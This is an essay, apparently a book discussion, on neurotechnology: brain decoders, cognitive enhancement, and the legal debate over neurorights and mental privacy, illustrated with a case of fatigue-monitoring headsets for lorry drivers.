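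The wristband also lacks a protection that people still have against brain decoders. According to *Demo*, a summary of a conference demonstration, Meta trained the wristband's software on data from thousands of people, so it works on a new wearer without personal calibration. Brain decoders mostly need recordings from the person being decoded, who can refuse to provide them or think about something else. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls this patient-by-patient data collection a major barrier to making speech devices widely available. Removing that barrier would help patients, but people who don't want their brains decoded would lose some of their protection.

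### Altering the brain

Doctors have used implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease for decades, and the current clearly reduces tremor in many patients. Meckel is more concerned with healthy people, for whom the benefits of electrical brain stimulation are much less impressive.

Modafinil, a medicine for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and methylphenidate, the active ingredient in Ritalin, can raise healthy people's scores on some tests of attention or memory. The average gains in controlled trials are small, and many tests show none. Modafinil helps more clearly when people have gone without sleep, which makes it more relevant to Meckel's chapter on a society that never rests than to the idea of a pill for brilliance. Both drugs can cause headaches, nausea and insomnia, and methylphenidate can also raise heart rate and blood pressure.

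The evidence for weak electrical stimulation through the scalp is less consistent. Some laboratories have reported better memory or attention after a session, but others have failed to reproduce such results. Many of the studies were small. Much of the current also flows through the skin without reaching the brain. Tingling, itching and reddened skin under the electrodes are common, but a violent reaction like Meckel's in Boston is not typical.

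Nobody has transferred a learned skill from one human brain to another either, a possibility Meckel raised at re:publica.

### Who gets the recordings?

The man in the home study can switch on a privacy mode when he doesn't want the system to record him, and the researchers can't analyse what he says while it is on. He needs it because the speech decoder runs continuously and keeps adjusting itself to his brain. In the San Francisco project, the university kept all the participant's data, and Facebook took no part in collecting it. Both arrangements came from medical research, which has ethics boards and consent forms.

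Someone who buys a headset has less protection. The recordings usually pass through the manufacturer's app, and the manufacturer writes the privacy policy. The company might keep the recordings to improve its decoder and later analyse them for something the buyer never agreed to, such as signs of illness. Old recordings may also become more revealing as decoding improves.

Employers and police have already used brain recordings, though for simpler purposes than reading sentences. Mining companies, for example, have equipped truck drivers with caps that measure brain activity and warn of drowsiness. A driver about to fall asleep may be glad of the warning but would probably not want a manager to keep a record of it.

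A court may rely on a mind-reading device long before there is good evidence that it works. In 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted a woman of murder partly on the basis of a brain test. Investigators had recorded electrical activity at her scalp while she listened to statements about the crime, and claimed the recordings showed she remembered taking part. Scientists outside India criticised the method as unproven, and in 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities could not impose such tests on anyone without consent.

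### The harm a bad detector can do

A detector that seems accurate can still do harm. Suppose a company screens 10,000 people for an intention to steal, and ten of them have it. The detector catches 90 per cent of those ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag nine would-be thieves and about 500 people who have no plan to steal, so a flagged person has less than a 2 per cent chance of being a would-be thief.

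The detector does so badly because what it is meant to detect is rare. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent people, there would still be about 100 false alarms for every nine correct hits. Retesting everyone it flags would help if the errors were random. But if an innocent person's brain activity resembles the target pattern, perhaps because the question makes them nervous, the second test may well repeat the mistake.

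The innocent people would also find it hard to defend themselves. Someone wrongly accused of stealing can produce a receipt or a witness, but nobody else can testify to what a person intended. The employer has little reason to look for mistakes if it can hire someone else.

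## Does the mind need a right of its own?

One remedy for detectors that accuse innocent people is a right to keep such devices off one's head. Meckel wants such a right, but it should also leave adults free to enhance their own brains. The freedom to refuse enhancement matters just as much to her, and in the bpb sample she insists that keeping up in the world must not depend on "electrifying" the mind.

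Hoppen and Spitzmüller report that in May 2017 Meckel was still asking her audience whether a right to mental self-determination existed. In the title of the twelfth chapter of her 2018 book, she calls it a human right. In the introduction, she leaves the practical questions open, such as who could guarantee the right and what duties people themselves would have. She also does not discuss children there, although other people decide almost everything for them.

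### One headset, several rights

Lawyers had been working on the same idea for years. In 2014, Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a human right to mental self-determination. Bublitz explained why at a public hearing of Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, recorded in its *Neue Neurotechnologien* (2026). He said that the law treats bodies and minds very differently, and that neurotechnology can greatly affect the mind while barely touching the body.

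The proposals are easiest to compare using a single case. Suppose a haulage company makes its drivers wear a headset that detects drowsiness, like the caps mining companies use, and sends a fatigue score to their manager. A later model also passes a weak current through the scalp to wake them.

*„Neurorechte“* (Hertz 2023), a legal analysis of these proposals, summarises Bublitz's version of the right. Nobody has a claim on another person's state of mind, unless that person has voluntarily accepted a duty, such as staying sober to drive. People are also free from interference with their brains, from punishment for their thoughts and from any obligation to reveal them. A lorry driver has accepted a duty to stay awake, so the company may object if the driver nods off, but it would need a very good justification for forcing electrical brain stimulation on anyone. The fatigue score is harder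 to judge, because tiredness isn't obviously a thought.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, who coined the word "neurorights", proposed four rights in 2017. Mental privacy would stop the company from collecting or storing the score without permission. Mental integrity would rule out unauthorised current, even if it caused no illness or trauma. Psychological continuity would protect a person's identity from changes they neither want nor notice, such as months of stimulation making a cautious driver reckless. Cognitive liberty would forbid the order to wear the headset. Hertz points out that Ienca and Andorno don't make clear whether a good enough reason could override these rights.

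The neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and his co-authors published a broader list of priorities in *Nature* the same year, covering privacy, identity and agency, enhancement, and bias in algorithms. Their concern about bias would apply if the company had tested its headset mainly on young men and the device misread older drivers' normal brain activity as drowsiness. They also warned that pressure to adopt enhancing devices could change social norms. They did not, however, work out the rights in detail.

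Farahany's version is the closest to Meckel's. In Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), she calls it cognitive liberty and uses it to update three existing rights: privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. In her example of fatigue monitoring, employees would have mental privacy by default, the law would have to spell out any exceptions, and they could find out what the device was tracking. Her right also includes the freedom to choose enhancement. Bublitz had defined cognitive liberty in 2013 as the right to alter one's mental states with such tools or to refuse, in a chapter whose title, "My Mind Is Mine!?", closely resembles Meckel's.

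Farahany also describes a situation in which the law might push someone to change their brain. American courts can reduce an injured person's compensation if that person failed to limit the damage. She asks whether a traumatised victim should therefore have to take medication to prevent psychological harm. Meckel's right not to have to decide *for* something would clearly apply here, since a court would be reducing the victim's compensation for refusing the medication.

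### The right that already exists

Hertz doubts that mental self-determination would add anything. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, already protects freedom of thought, as does Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights. She argues that courts could read "thought" to include all neural activity. Freedom of thought would then cover everything the headset records or changes.

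Courts don't consistently read it that way. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly described Article 9 as protecting views that are reasonably serious, coherent and important. That would include a driver's politics but not their tiredness or mood. Hertz cites evidence for a broader reading, including *Salonen v Finland*, a 1997 decision that treated parents' wish to give their child a particular name as a thought. The UN Human Rights Committee refers to thoughts "on all matters", and in ordinary speech people say they have thought about buying a pair of shoes. Any interference with neurons could also change the result of someone's thinking, so it makes little sense to protect only the finished opinion.

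She objects that a new right could offer less protection. Freedom of thought is absolute, so a state cannot justify violating it by pointing to some public benefit. A government could weigh Bublitz's right, which is not absolute, against public health, for example. States might also use negotiations over a new right to weaken existing ones, and every added right makes human rights harder to monitor and enforce. A new right would not automatically make the law clearer either, because its supporters have left much of its content open.

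But a right without exceptions becomes harder to apply the more it covers. If it covers every recording of neural activity, courts have to deal with doctors who monitor unconscious patients and airlines that monitor pilots to keep them awake. Hertz replies that courts can allow for such cases when they decide what counts as a violation. They already do this with the absolute ban on inhuman treatment, which some compulsory medical treatment does not breach. The right then stays absolute in name, but judges still have to weigh the reasons for interfering with it when they define a violation. At the Deutscher Ethikrat hearing, the lawyer Hans-Georg Dederer called a similar move by Bublitz "ein juristischer Trick" (a legal trick).

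A new right wouldn't repeal freedom of thought. It would weaken protection only if courts treated it as a replacement in cases about the brain, and its drafters could add a sentence ruling that out. Freedom of thought has been in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights since 1948, and neither the UN committee nor the European court has seriously examined what it means. Hertz's reading of it is good, but it isn't yet the law, and drivers might wait a long time for a court to adopt it.

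The two sides are closer than this suggests. Hertz accepts that a non-binding declaration of a new right could encourage courts to develop the existing one, and she leaves open whether states should eventually adopt the new one. Ienca told the hearing that he cares more about whether people have adequate protection than about whether neurorights are new. Bublitz now recommends absolute protection for a narrow "Denkraum", or thinking space. Under his proposal, existing rights, which allow exceptions, would cover most of what today's devices can do.

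Bublitz's thinking space covers trivial thoughts as well as important ones, because thinking constantly jumps between the two. A device would violate it even by revealing only what kind of mental activity someone was engaged in, such as daydreaming or doing sums. The fatigue headset probably wouldn't violate it, but a headset that measures concentration might. Ienca described one that BrainCo had tested in Chinese primary schools, which showed a green light when a child was concentrating and a red one when the child was distracted. Bublitz's approach is the most workable of the proposals, since it could rule out the school device without ruling out every cockpit safety device.

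### What lawmakers have done

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to explicitly protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires lawmakers to safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled against the American company Emotiv in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset, and the company had stored recordings of his brain activity. The judges ordered the company to delete the recordings and held that using such data for research, even in anonymous form, required his specific consent.

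The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a company. It is weaker evidence that Chile needed a new right, because the judges also relied on privacy, and ordinary data protection law could have dealt with much of the complaint.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, a gap that Farahany and colleagues also discuss. At least four states have extended their own laws to neural data. Colorado and California did so in 2024 and Montana in 2025, while Connecticut's rules took effect in July 2026. These laws would do little for the lorry drivers. Colorado's privacy act doesn't cover employees, and it protects neural data only when a company uses or intends to use them for identification. California's covers employees, but its main extra protection is a right to limit certain uses of the data, not a right to take the headset off.

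California's definition of neural data also excludes information that a company infers from other sources. A company may draw the same conclusion from a camera that watches a driver's eyelids as from the headset, but the camera's results are not neural data. A driver who loses their job over a fatigue score is affected the same way whichever device produced it. Ienca and the neuroscientist Philipp Kellmeyer both argued at the Deutscher Ethikrat hearing that the conclusions matter more than the type of data.

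UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. The text isn't binding, though Bublitz considers China and Russia's support for it an achievement. He thinks governments have perhaps five years to agree on further rules before the devices become too common to regulate.

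In the European Union, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. According to its preamble, which mentions systems that detect tired drivers, fatigue isn't an emotion. The company could therefore use the headset to detect drowsiness, but generally not boredom or anger. As of March 2026, neural data as such were not among the specially protected categories in EU data protection law. Bublitz was trying to have them added through the Digital Omnibus, a pending revision of the EU's digital rules. A fatigue score may already count as health data, depending on what it reveals.

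Whether the EU's strict rules for medical products apply to a consumer device depends largely on how the company describes it. A device that "treats" depression is covered, but one that "supports mental health" may not be. Laura Bernáez Timón of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told the hearing about a study of 100 companies selling neurotechnology for wellness. Roughly half did not clearly disclose that their products had no medical certification, and nearly 40 per cent gave no evidence for their claims. Ordinary EU law already requires products to be safe, and the European Commission says this includes safety for mental health. Bublitz would therefore rather have a standard test of a device's psychological effects than another statute.

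Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, doesn't mention freedom of thought. But in 2011 the Federal Court of Justice refused to admit a recording of a suspect talking to himself in his car, which the police had bugged. The judges treated this as thinking aloud and therefore as absolutely protected. Bublitz argues that if the police may not listen to a man talking to himself, they certainly may not read his thoughts with a machine.

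Albers (2016), in *Grundrechtsschutz und Innovationserfordernisse angesichts neuartiger Einblicke und Eingriffe in das Gehirn*, asked whether German constitutional law could develop a separate right to neural self-determination. The Federal Constitutional Court's right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems is a precedent. Dederer was still raising a similar possibility in March 2026. Bublitz suggested that parliament pass a freedom of thought act by March 2028, for the 180th anniversary of the 1848 revolution. The ethics council was preparing its own opinion.

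An older rule may give German drivers more practical help. An employer with a works council, the elected body that represents employees, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. This helps because a driver who needs the job can't easily refuse on their own, however good the consent form is.

### When nobody gives an order

All these rules depend on someone being responsible, such as a company that stores recordings or an employer that demands a headset. Meckel's harder worry is about harm for which no one is obviously to blame. Even if the company did not require headsets, some drivers could buy ones that stimulate the brain and then make more deliveries, and the others would soon look slow. A right to mental self-determination would give the slower drivers no one to sue, because everyone who uses a headset has consented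 and nobody has read or altered anyone else's brain.

The evidence that such pressure will arise is mixed. At the Deutscher Ethikrat hearing, the psychologist Bertolt Meyer presented a study by his doctoral student Theresa Wehrle in which 1,200 people read descriptions of brain implants. They expected little social pressure to use an implant that took people beyond normal abilities, but more to use one that restored lost movement. Another study from Meyer's group found that people regard healthy individuals with technical upgrades as competent but cold, so enhancement might even damage someone's reputation.

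However, these participants were imagining devices that hardly anyone owns. Meyer recalled that people once looked like idiots for answering a mobile phone on a bus. He sees professionals giving confidential documents to ChatGPT because it saves them a day's work. He thinks people drop their ethical objections once a technology is useful enough to them, which is very close to Meckel's argument about convenience.

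Lawmakers can remove some of the pressure by limiting what employers may know. German law forbids employers to demand genetic tests or to accept results that an employee volunteers. Without the second ban, people with good results would hand them over and everybody else would look suspicious. A similar rule for neural data would stop a driver from winning a job with an excellent attention score. It wouldn't help against a colleague who works faster, since the employer can see that without brain data.

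A ban on the devices would protect that colleague, as doping rules protect athletes who would rather not take drugs. The AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative techniques that work below the level of awareness, even when people consent to them. Bublitz accepted that such bans take away some freedom. He and Kellmeyer have also proposed a temporary halt to non-medical implants until researchers can measure their psychological effects properly. Meckel's position makes a ban difficult for her to accept, because it would protect people who refuse enhancement by taking the choice away from those who want it. Her two freedoms conflict here, and she gives no rule in her introduction for choosing between them.

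The law can sometimes avoid that choice by limiting the competition. EU rules generally allow lorry drivers nine hours of driving a day, or ten hours twice a week. A driver whose headset keeps them alert for fourteen hours still has to stop, so other drivers have less reason to buy one. The limit works because a device in the cab can record driving time. Similar limits would be much harder to enforce for students revising at home or people trying to think of a better idea than their colleagues.
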